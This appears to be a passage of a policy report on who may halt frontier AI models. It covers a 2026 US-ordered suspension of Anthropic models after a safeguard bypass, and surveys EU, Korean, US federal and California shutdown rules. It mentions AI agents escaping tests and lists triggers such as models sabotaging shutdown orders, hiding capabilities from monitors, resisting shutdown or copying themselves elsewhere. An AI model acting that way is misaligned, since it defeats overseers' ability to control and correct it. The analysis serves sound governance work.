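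Paying companies for needless halts could make officials too timid. The right threshold for a halt can be very low, so a state that paid for every needless one would often penalise good decisions. European medicines law sets a stricter test for compensation. In 2000 the European Commission ordered the withdrawal of several appetite suppressants, and the courts later annulled the decision because the Commission had lacked the power to make it. One manufacturer, Artegodan, sued for its losses of about €1.4 million, but the courts rejected the claim because they did not consider the breach serious enough. This test protects officials who make an honest mistake, but it leaves some companies with losses they did nothing to deserve.

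When a halt proves justified, the company that caused the danger can reasonably bear the cost. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing agreed to pay $1.77 billion to airlines and $500 million to the families of crash victims. But some companies don't have enough money to cover the harm they cause. The railway at Lac-Mégantic had C$25 million in liability insurance and soon went bankrupt. The settlement fund for victims and creditors came to more than C$430 million, with contributions from other companies. Requiring companies to carry insurance in proportion to the hazard may therefore do more good than imposing larger fines.

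Officials themselves are seldom held liable for their mistakes. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the Supreme Court held that people could not sue the US government over the FAA's allegedly negligent certification of a Boeing 707 in which a fire had killed most of those on board. The immunity covers decisions that involve judgement and policy, even bad ones. It lets officials decide on the evidence without fearing a lawsuit, but it also removes one reason to be careful.

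Limited immunity can encourage people lower in an organisation to report their mistakes. An American pilot who inadvertently breaks a rule and reports it to a NASA-run programme within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. Fear of prosecution tends to keep people quiet. After Lac-Mégantic, prosecutors charged the engineer, the controller and a manager with criminal negligence causing death, and a jury acquitted all three in 2018.

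Published reasons matter more where lawsuits are impossible. Before the MAX returned, DeFazio and Larsen (2020), who chaired the House committee and its aviation subcommittee, urged the FAA to release the data behind any decision to lift the grounding. The FAA published the advisory board's report and answered public comments. It was much less open about its earlier decision to let the MAX keep flying. It refused to tell the committee which officials had known of the December 2018 forecast of 15 crashes, and Bahrami said he was not familiar with the details. When an agency decides against a halt, its record should therefore name the person who decided.

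## The 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 as a worked example

In June 2026 the US government limited the release of a frontier AI model for the first time. It ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew both models for all users. The suspension lasted 19 days. Officials, the company and outside experts have disclosed enough to fill in much of an authority chart for the suspension, but some entries are still blank and others have two conflicting answers.

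### From release to return

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9 with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted organisations, which used it to find and repair flaws in their own software.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and told the company. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the flaw on June 11 during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. The next day the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

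At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use either model anywhere in the world. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had taken both models offline.

On June 26, Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of American organisations. He withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1.

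| Question | Answer for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | State of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| What can people stop, and with what side effects? | Anthropic could withdraw both models within hours, but only from everyone, including security teams that relied on them. | Settled |
| Who may stop it? | Anthropic, at any time. The Commerce Department claimed the power under export law. | Contested |
| What evidence is enough? | Officials relied on a way past the safeguards but published no threshold. | Contested and partly undisclosed |
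| Whose knowledge counts? | Amazon's report started the process, and government testers judged the repair. | Partly undisclosed |
| Who must act? | Anthropic had to comply or face penalties. No official had a duty to order a halt. | Settled |
| Who can overrule the halt? | The President, and possibly a court. | Untested |
| Who permits resumption? | Lutnick signed the letters after several agencies agreed. | Criteria undisclosed |
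| Who answers for mistakes? | Anthropic and its customers bore the cost. Nobody has ruled on whether the halt was needless. | Blank |

### An order aimed at foreigners that reached everyone

The Commerce Department could not shut down Claude Fable 5 itself, so Lutnick relied on the threat of criminal and civil penalties to make Anthropic do it. The shutdown went well technically. Anthropic withdrew the model less than five hours after the letter and kept its other models running.

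The order's breadth seems to have been intended, and not just a side effect of Anthropic being unable to separate foreign users from American ones. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), citing a US official, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, telephoned Lutnick that night when he realised the models would have to go offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

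If that account is right, Lutnick used a power over exports to take a product away from Americans at home, whom export law does not cover. The result also depended on Anthropic not checking its users' nationality. A company that did could have fully obeyed the letter and kept serving its American customers, and Lutnick would have missed his goal.

The ban on foreign employees was a more practical mistake. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, pointed out that such controls could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem (Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The American workplace statute lets a court exempt the people needed to shut a process down safely. Lutnick did not exempt Anthropic's foreign staff until June 26, two weeks into the repair, and then only for Mythos 5.

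### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce tell one company, privately and with immediate effect, that a particular export needs a licence. Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly for chip exports to China, but never this broadly, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The government did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg did four days later.

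Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two provisions as the letter's legal basis. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers exports that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, so it is an odd basis for barring a Canadian engineer in San Francisco.

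The main legal dispute is whether using a model counts as exporting it. A user sends text to Anthropic's servers and gets text back, without receiving the model's weights, the numbers that make it up. Commerce had issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought Commerce lacked that power.

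Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests the government might reply that access could amount to a slow transfer of the technology, because foreign laboratories can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train their own on the answers. But the export rules exempt the release of compiled software to foreigners inside the United States, even though a determined engineer can reverse-engineer the source code from it. The essay concludes that treating a chat with Fable 5 as a release of its technology would be a considerable stretch.

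Rozenshtein was more generous on June 15, before the letter was public. He called the legal framework "facially plausible" and considered the case strongest for controlling the weights and weaker for controlling dangerous answers. He thought a ban on all foreign access would need proof that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". The sceptics seem to have the better argument based on the published text, but no judge has ruled on the question.

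### The evidence for a halt

Both sides accepted that Amazon had found a way past the safeguards, but they disagreed about how much this mattered. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, described the bypass as making a cyber weapon operable. Lutnick wrote that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald.

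Anthropic replied that attackers would gain almost nothing. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several weaker models found the same software flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the one attack demonstrated in Amazon's report.

In the threshold formula, this is a claim about L, the loss that a halt would avert. The 1% threshold in the earlier example assumed that L was 99 times the loss caused by a needless halt. If attackers can get nearly the same help elsewhere, so that L is no larger than the loss from a needless halt, the danger must be at least 50% likely to justify halting. A real fault in the safeguards therefore may not justify withdrawing the model.

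Anthropic tested its own case, and it had a product to sell. The government's best argument is that nobody could be sure on June 12 how far the fault went. Anthropic itself considered Fable 5 too dangerous for general release without safeguards, and a small gap might have led to a larger one. Stopping for a few days to find out would have been like closing a reactor for an inspection. This reasoning supports a short halt better than one lasting 19 days. It also gives the government a reason to publish its findings, which it has not done in any detail.

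The reason for stopping Mythos 5 is harder to reconstruct. A fault in Fable 5's safeguards revealed little about a model that had fewer safeguards and went only to approved users. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, describe another possible reason. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for an earlier version of Mythos, and Anthropic later added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company when asked. The National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. So the halt may have had two triggers, and the public argument has mostly been about one of them.

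Some observers also suspected that Commerce had acted out of spite. In a separate dispute, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk. In August a federal judge called the Pentagon's measures illegal and baseless (Michigan Public, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). That ruling doesn't show that spite motivated Commerce in June, and officials put pressure on OpenAI within two weeks. But without a published threshold, Commerce could not easily prove that it would have treated another company the same way.

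### Whose technical judgement counted

Amazon's warning deserved attention because the company had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and had little obvious reason to exaggerate. But Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every frontier model, and the order covered only Anthropic's models. Bessent does not directly oversee AI testing, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

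It is unclear who in the government checked Amazon's findings before Lutnick signed. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of Commerce. He said there was no interagency review because a letter of this kind did not need one (S&P Global (2026)). A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once the issue clearly needed attention, which leaves open whether the results arrived before the order.

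In its account of that day, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complains that the government had given it only verbal evidence. A senior official, whom the Atlantic Council quotes from Politico, called export controls "a last resort" and said the administration had first spent hours begging the company to cooperate. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because officials may well have pleaded for hours on June 12 without showing the company a written finding.

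Outside experts could object to the order, but they had no formal role and nobody had to answer them. Alex Stamos, a former security chief of Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the order and to assess AI risks through an "open, scientific and transparent process" (*An Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*). The signatories argued that other leading models had the same weakness and that the order hurt defenders more than attackers. Nearly 150 security leaders had signed by June 16 (Axios, *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). Several run security companies and had an interest in keeping such tools available, but they also knew the subject well.

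### Routes of appeal

Lutnick's letter explained how to apply for a licence, but applying is of little use to a company that thinks it should not need one. Commerce's general rules also let companies ask the head of the export bureau to reconsider the bureau's actions, but here that official's superior had signed the order.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 and asked a federal court to cancel the order. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, therefore goes a little too far in arguing that there is no appeal and that a company cannot turn to the courts when the government need not publish its reasons. But the 2018 export-control statute exempts most decisions under it from the ordinary rules for court review of agency decisions, so a challenger has to argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, not merely that it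 judged the evidence badly.

Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) records that Legion dropped the case after access returned. The Gulf drilling case also ended without a decision on whether the first order was legal. A halt of less than three weeks will usually end before a court can rule on it, and the next company to receive such a letter will be just as unsure whether it is lawful.

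### The terms of resumption

Four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions on June 18. They asked what criteria he would use to restore access and who in the administration would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). It is a bad sign that members of Congress had to ask this six days after the order.

Anthropic's engineers negotiated with several agencies at once. The company first said it had already solved the problem, according to the official who spoke to Axios. CAISI and the NSA rejected its changes as inadequate and asked for more. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that stopped the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked more of programmers' harmless requests. The agency heads gradually approved.

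Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. CAISI could have believed this and still wanted this gap closed. But if the old safeguards were that strong, it matters more why the gap justified a worldwide halt, and CAISI's own findings would help answer that question.

The staged return was sensible. Mythos 5 went first to organisations that defend critical infrastructure, which had the most to gain from it and were the easiest to vet. Fable 5 followed once the new classifier was ready.

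The final terms covered much more than the fault. In a letter of June 30, according to a Reuters report by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, Lutnick recorded Anthropic's promise to work with the government on protocols for future models and to report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. According to the Atlantic Council, Mythos 5 also stayed limited to approved American organisations, so officials still had a say in who could use it after the formal controls ended.

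Some of these commitments are reasonable in themselves, but a company losing customers every day will agree to a lot to restart, and promises about future models had little to do with fixing this one. The conditions for the 737 MAX's return to service were in a public directive that any airline could read. Anthropic's were in a private letter, so its competitors could only guess whether the same terms would apply to them.

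### The delay of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had a new model, GPT-5.6, ready in the same month. On June 25, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked the company to restrict it to government-approved partners. OpenAI agreed. About 20 companies got the model the next day, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that officials were approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). The administration cleared a wider launch in early July, which OpenAI planned for July 9 (Axios' *Scoop*, 2026).

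The public did not have the model yet, so this was a veto rather than a halt. Nobody had formally granted this veto power. Neither office licenses AI models, and the executive order of June 2 expressly declined to authorise compulsory approval before release. OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step taken at the government's request. Perez says the company complied under protest and traces the government's leverage to voluntary testing agreements.

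The withdrawal of Fable 5 two weeks earlier presumably helped too. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public and had just seen a rival lose its best product in an evening. Kessler drew the connection himself in July when he told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate. Real authority here came from a threat that officials had shown they would carry out, whereas in the earlier cases it mostly came from having better information.

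The informal route did less damage, because no customer lost a product it already depended on and the restriction ended in about two weeks. Asking before a release is usually better than halting it afterwards, for the same reason that a review board examines a drug trial before the first patient enrols. But a request leaves even less to review than Lutnick's letter did. A court can strike down an order that exceeds an official's powers, but a company that agrees to a request has no order to challenge. The businesses left off the list of 20 also had no decision to appeal, although some may have competed with businesses on it.

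### A working switch and missing rules

The June halt worked as a tool of control. Officials reached the person who could stop the models, he stopped them the same evening, and the company restored them in stages after government specialists had tested a repair. Many halts in older industries went worse. The weaknesses were nearly all in governance. The legal power was disputed, nobody had written down the trigger, there was no clear record of who had checked the evidence, and the restart criteria emerged during the negotiations.

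In its June 12 statement, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Atlantic Council offers a design for such a process. Congress would write public criteria for restricting a model and have CAISI evaluate it. The export bureau could act only on CAISI's written finding. Congressional committees would see the finding within 48 hours, and an emergency order would expire after 30 days unless new evidence supported renewing it.

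Most of this would have helped in June, although the 30-day limit would not have affected a 19-day halt. The weak point is that it requires a finding of "broad, ongoing harm". An official who must wait until harm is broad cannot prevent it, and would be in a worse position than the nuclear regulators who thought they needed proof of a leak at Davis-Besse. A better test would require a finding of serious and probable harm, with a comparison to what other available models can do. Commerce would then have had to address Anthropic's strongest argument before the halt, or within a day or two of it.

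The Atlantic Council also warns that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if that information can be used against them. Companies could also stop reporting faults in each other's models. One Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues were joking about their employer having "snitched".

Cato objects to the power itself, arguing that a president could withdraw a model on a whim, perhaps because its answers seemed too "woke". It cites a warning from Emil Michael, the vice chair of the White House's AI task force, that the government would probably use export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate". The concern is fair, because failing to cooperate is not evidence that a model is unsafe, and a trigger defined that way would let officials punish a company for arguing with them. But the objection applies more to undefined discretion than to emergency halts,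 and a narrow statute would address much of it.

Kessler told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Standing rules on AI companies might have done little about a fault discovered within two days of a release. But the rules missing in June were mostly for officials, and they need not have delayed the suspension. Lutnick could have sent the same letter just as soon, with a page of reasons, an exemption for the engineers making the repair, an expiry date, and the name of the person who would decide on the restart.

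## Who may halt a frontier AI model under laws, bills and company rules

Lutnick used export law against Fable 5 because no American statute gave him a more suitable power to halt an AI model. Most of the laws other governments have passed about stopping AI would not have helped him much. Perez surveyed forty instruments, including statutes, technical standards and company policies, and found that only seven contain binding requirements to stop something or to be able to stop it. These are the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean framework acts and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence.

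Several of the seven stop a licence, a type of content or a service rather than the AI system itself. Under the California act, a company that licenses out a content generator must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee has disabled its provenance labels, but the generator can keep running for everyone else. China's 2023 measures require providers to stop generating and transmitting illegal content, and let regulators suspend a service if the provider refuses to make corrections. China's 2026 measures on human-like AI services require providers to limit or stop a service when they discover a major security threat.

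Only the EU act, the older of the two Korean acts and the Vietnamese law provide for stopping a system in operation. Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, most clearly separates the duties of companies from the powers of the state. After a serious incident, developers and providers must repair, suspend or recall the system, and state agencies can order a suspension "when necessary", whether or not the company has failed to act. During a transition period, officials can act on a risk of serious harm alone if the system was already running when the law took effect. They can therefore intervene earlier with old systems than with new ones, which is hard to justify.

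### The EU's stop button

The EU AI Act applies its strictest duties to "high-risk" systems, such as those that score borrowers or sort job applications. Article 14(4)(e) requires the provider, usually the company that built the system, to let a human overseer interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, assigns the overseer. Article 14 does not define a safe state or specify whether the overseer's manager may restart the system immediately, and it gives no public authority the power to order a stop.

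Article 26(5) adds a duty to halt. For example, if a bank has reason to think that using a credit-scoring system as the provider instructs may endanger people's rights, it must suspend its use and inform the provider and the national authority. But the bank usually can't inspect the model and relies on the provider's account of how it should behave. Perez calls this a self-judging trigger, because the firm that has to stop also decides whether the evidence is strong enough. The suspension covers only that bank, so others can keep using the same system.

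National authorities have separate powers, which resemble a product recall:

| Article | When it applies | What the authority does |
|---|---|---|
| 79 | A system presents a risk and breaks the Act's rules | Requires the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most, and acts itself if the operator does not |
| 80 | A provider has classified its system as not high-risk, and the authority doubts this | Checks the classification and can require compliance |
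| 81 | Other countries or the Commission object to a national measure | The Commission decides whether the measure was justified. If it was, all member states must restrict the system |
| 82 | A high-risk system obeys the Act but is still dangerous | Requires the operator to remove the risk |

Article 82 is the most useful of these because a company cannot defend a dangerous system by showing that it followed every rule. But other countries do not have to follow when one country acts under Article 82, whereas they must when the system has broken the rules. An authority can set a deadline shorter than 15 working days, but the procedure still suits slower harms, such as those from a faulty hiring tool, better than fast ones, such as an AI agent emptying bank accounts.

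These articles apply to systems built for a particular use, but a frontier model is usually a general-purpose model that other firms build on. Article 93 lets the European Commission request that a provider of such a model restrict, withdraw or recall it. Despite the word "request", a provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Perez found no other binding provision that applies to general-purpose models themselves. It is less clear whether the Commission can use Article 93 to stop a model already in use, because the Act defines the recall of an AI system to include disabling its use, but that definition does not mention models.

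A scientific panel of outside experts can send the European Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission may then evaluate the model, but the panel can't require it to act on the alert or compel a company to provide access to its model.

The powers in Articles 79 to 83 and Article 93 have applied since August 2, 2026. The Act originally set the same date for the duties in Articles 14 and 26, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 for most high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A deployer should check which date covers its system before relying on a legal right to a stop button.

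### Korea's shutdown requests

Europe requires a stop button, but no official can order anyone to press it. Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization has nearly the opposite gap. Under Article 60, the head of any central government agency may request an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and whoever receives the request must comply unless they have good cause not to. But the science minister can only recommend, not require, that companies build the means to carry out a shutdown.

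The Korean trigger has the advantage of not depending on the company's own judgement of the danger. The choice of authority is weaker, because each agency head may assume that a better-qualified agency is handling the problem. Perez doubts that a power spread across the whole government, with no staff assigned to it, would work in an emergency.

Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, lets the science minister order a company to stop breaking its safety duties, but only after an investigation. The law mentions emergency shutdown once, in a clause about funding research on how to do it.

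### Voluntary commitments in the United States

Executive Order 14,409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, directs officials to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order assigns AI security tasks to five officials, including the homeland security and treasury secretaries, but puts none of them in charge.

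The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on September 29, is also voluntary, though the President called it "morally binding". Executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI endorsed four layers of control: internal safeguards, an internal safety team, an outside auditor and a board committee. Reuters reported in early December that the companies had agreed to set up the teams and hire the auditors by the end of the month. The accord does not provide for halting a system, so an auditor who found an urgent danger could tell the company but not force it to halt the system.

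State laws have produced more information about incidents without giving anyone the authority to act on it. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, within 24 hours if people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that SB 53 sets a high threshold for what companies must report, and that advocates of tighter rules want to lower it. A lower threshold would bring in more reports, but neither law specifies what officials should do with them.

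### The AI Kill Switch Act

A bill now before the House of Representatives would require companies to have a way to stop a model and would name an official who could order them to use it. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on July 23.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover a system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices. The company must also offer such technology to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These limits would exclude small firms, but also a new laboratory with a very capable model and few customers. The Secretary of Homeland Security could close that gap, because the bill requires the Secretary to update the definitions of covered systems and companies every year.

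Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary would also have to consider whether to require less drastic measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version, and whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

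The Secretary could issue an emergency order after determining, in consultation with the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, that one of four kinds of incident had occurred outside structured testing:

- Something sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system did something its developer or operator did not intend, and this killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.
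- The system concealed a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The company would have to carry out the order, preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then verify this by audit or inspection, and the Secretary would report to Congress. Anadolu Agency notes that the government would have no switch of its own and no direct access to the company's servers. It would depend on the threat of fines, up to $20 million a day for defying an order and $2 million a day for other violations. At the higher rate, a company with the minimum qualifying revenue would owe a full year's revenue after 25 days. But the Secretary could impose a fine only after notice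 and a chance for a hearing, and the model might keep running in the meantime unless a court intervened.

A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours. The order would stay in force, and the request would fail if the Secretary didn't answer within five days. The company would also have 60 days from the order's issue to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review it. This procedure is a quick and fairly safe way to contest the original decision, but it doesn't suit a company that has repaired its model three months later. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no test for lifting one, so that company would depend on the Secretary choosing to lift it.

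### The sponsors' case and Thierer's objections

In *AI is already too powerful*, Lieu (2026) compares the bill to existing powers to recall contaminated food, hazardous toys and defective cars. Lieu describes the June order against Fable 5 as an improvised use of a "blunt trade instrument", with no defined thresholds and no options between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. This criticism is fair, but the bill might not have authorised the order, because nobody had shown that the model had concealed anything or pursued a goal of its own.

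The intrusion at Hugging Face, which prompted the bill, may not have met the bill's triggers. It began in a test, and Anadolu Agency notes that the triggers generally exclude structured testing. A government lawyer could argue that the test stopped being structured once the agents escaped. It would be better for the bill to settle this question before an emergency.

Lieu also describes a shutdown as a last resort for a model that "poses a catastrophic risk". The text is narrower than that description because it requires an incident to have already happened, though some of the listed incidents, such as concealment, could occur before anyone was hurt. It is also broader, because a loss-of-control scenario has no minimum level of harm. A customer-service agent that pursued an unintended goal of ending calls quickly might qualify. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident, which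 should rule out a shutdown in that case, but the text does not require officials to try a lesser measure first.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* that the government is very unlikely to be able to use the bill quickly enough against a cyberattack. That is probably right for an attack that takes minutes. The shutdown capability that the bill requires a company to maintain could still help, because the company could use it long before the Secretary had consulted two other officials.

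Thierer also expects companies to treat the legal standard as a ceiling and stop competing on safety. This can happen when a regulator writes a detailed checklist. It is less worrying when companies have promised little themselves, as they have about stopping released models.

He argues that American law doesn't bind Chinese developers, so American ones would bear the burden alone. But maintaining a switch should cost little for a company with $500 million in revenue, and Chinese regulators can already suspend AI services in China. The burden would become serious if officials used the power often or unpredictably.

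The danger of abuse is Thierer's strongest point. He calls a government kill switch over a communications technology "extraordinarily dangerous" if someone misuses it, and raises the constitutional protection of free speech. One clause in the bill supports his concern. It would let the Secretary order the suspension of accounts that the Secretary identifies as risking a violation of the law or of the company's terms of service. The Secretary could do this only after an incident, and the suspension would have to be proportionate to it. But ordinary breaches of a company's terms have little to do with catastrophic AI, so removing the clause would not weaken the bill.

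According to Lieu, 86% of voters support requiring companies to maintain the ability to shut their systems down. This figure does not measure how many of those voters would want the Secretary of Homeland Security to decide when to use that ability.

### California's proposed emergency orders

California considered a shutdown requirement before Congress did. SB 1047 would have required large developers to be able to shut down a model, its training and any derivatives they controlled, and to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. On September 18, 2026, after AI agents had broken out of several tests, he ordered state agencies to recommend how the state could require a kill switch.

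The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, dated November 16, recommends that state officials be able to order an immediate shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes the trigger as compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk of losing human control. The company would have to comply at once but could ask the court reviewing the order to suspend it in the meantime.

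Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and cancel the order once the imminent danger passed. The state's emergency services office would then investigate what happened and update its guidance. The proposal is better in these respects than the AI Kill Switch Act, which has no rule for ending an order. The proposal also lets officials act on a threat before an incident occurs.

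The report also gives companies more to prepare. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, published in the United Arab Emirates, describes shutdown protocols that developers would draw up with their cloud providers for stopping training, disabling agents and restricting access. Independent testers would check the protocols periodically, including whether a model could resist the shutdown or copy itself to another server. A model already running on outside servers would still be difficult to disable, according to the report.

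Letting the state step in only after the company has failed to act makes sense if the company is competent and honest, since its engineers know the system best. But the state would need a deadline after which delay counts as refusal, because a company could keep promising a repair by the end of the week without quite refusing. FirstEnergy, for example, asked for more time to inspect Davis-Besse rather than refusing.

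The word "compelling" could cause similar trouble if judges take it to mean that the disaster must be almost certain. A statute could prevent this by stating that the threat need not be more likely than not.

None of this is law yet. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, has promised to work with the legislature on "real shutdown authority", and lawmakers return to Sacramento on December 7. In the part of a statement quoted by Jefferson Public Radio, Anthropic's chief global affairs officer welcomed the report's contribution on independent evaluation but took no position on the shutdown power.

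The report also recommends limiting the use of AI to design AI and licensing auditors, whom the state might assign to companies. A staff member at METR told a state senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. An official deciding on a shutdown would have more reason to trust an auditor whom the company had not hired.

### FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI

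Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three broader proposals from members of Congress, as they stood on December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they rely on different tools.

| Proposal | Status | Main control over a model |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | House bill, introduced in July and since revised | The government could block a dangerous model, but the bill sets no binding federal safety standards |
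| MONITOR Act | Senate proposal | A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators would work inside companies, and the government could limit how fast capabilities grow |

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). This trigger is better than one that requires an incident to have happened, because the Secretary could stop training before anyone used the model. The bill also created an under secretary who could license outside organisations to assess the companies.

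Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would give the regulator a veto over releases. A developer would have to persuade the regulator that its model was safe, instead of the regulator having to show that it was dangerous. The regulator could no longer block a release informally, as the White House did with GPT-5.6, and would have to issue a decision that anyone could review. But approval before release does not deal with faults found later, such as the one researchers found in Fable 5 two days after its release, so the regulator would also need the power to withdraw approval.

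The SAFE AI Act would do most to inform the government, because its evaluators would not need a company's invitation. It would also make developers liable for harm when their models take unintended actions against other people. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months, a long time when companies release new frontier models every few months.

Federal proposals now treat state law differently than they did in the summer. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that the package containing the FRONTIER Act would, for three years, override state laws on how companies build AI models, and would move the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois to the federal level. According to Transformer, none of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws, so California could keep its own shutdown power if it enacts one.

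The AI Kill Switch Act lets Homeland Security decide whether to halt a model, the three newer proposals give that decision to Commerce, and California would have a third authority. If any one of them could halt a model, one would be more likely to respond to a real danger, but a company might need permission from all three to restart. Congress could reduce the delay by naming one agency to decide, for all three, whether the problem has been fixed.

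Some other proposals would allocate almost no authority. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban companies from developing superintelligent AI. WLRN reports that they define this partly as systems that match or exceed human cognitive abilities. A ban is pure regulation, but someone would still have to decide whether a particular model had reached that level, and whoever did would hold most of the power.

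### Company rules on halting models

Companies do not need a statute to switch off a model on their own servers, but an employee who sees a released model behaving dangerously needs to know whether she may stop it. Perez found that none of the safety frameworks of the three leading American developers provides for halting a model already in use.

| Framework | What it commits the company to stop or hold back |
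|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Delay development and deployment as needed, in two of three scenarios about what competitors do |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Withhold deployment if the remaining risk is unacceptable |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | Halt further development at the "Critical" capability level until it has specified adequate safeguards |

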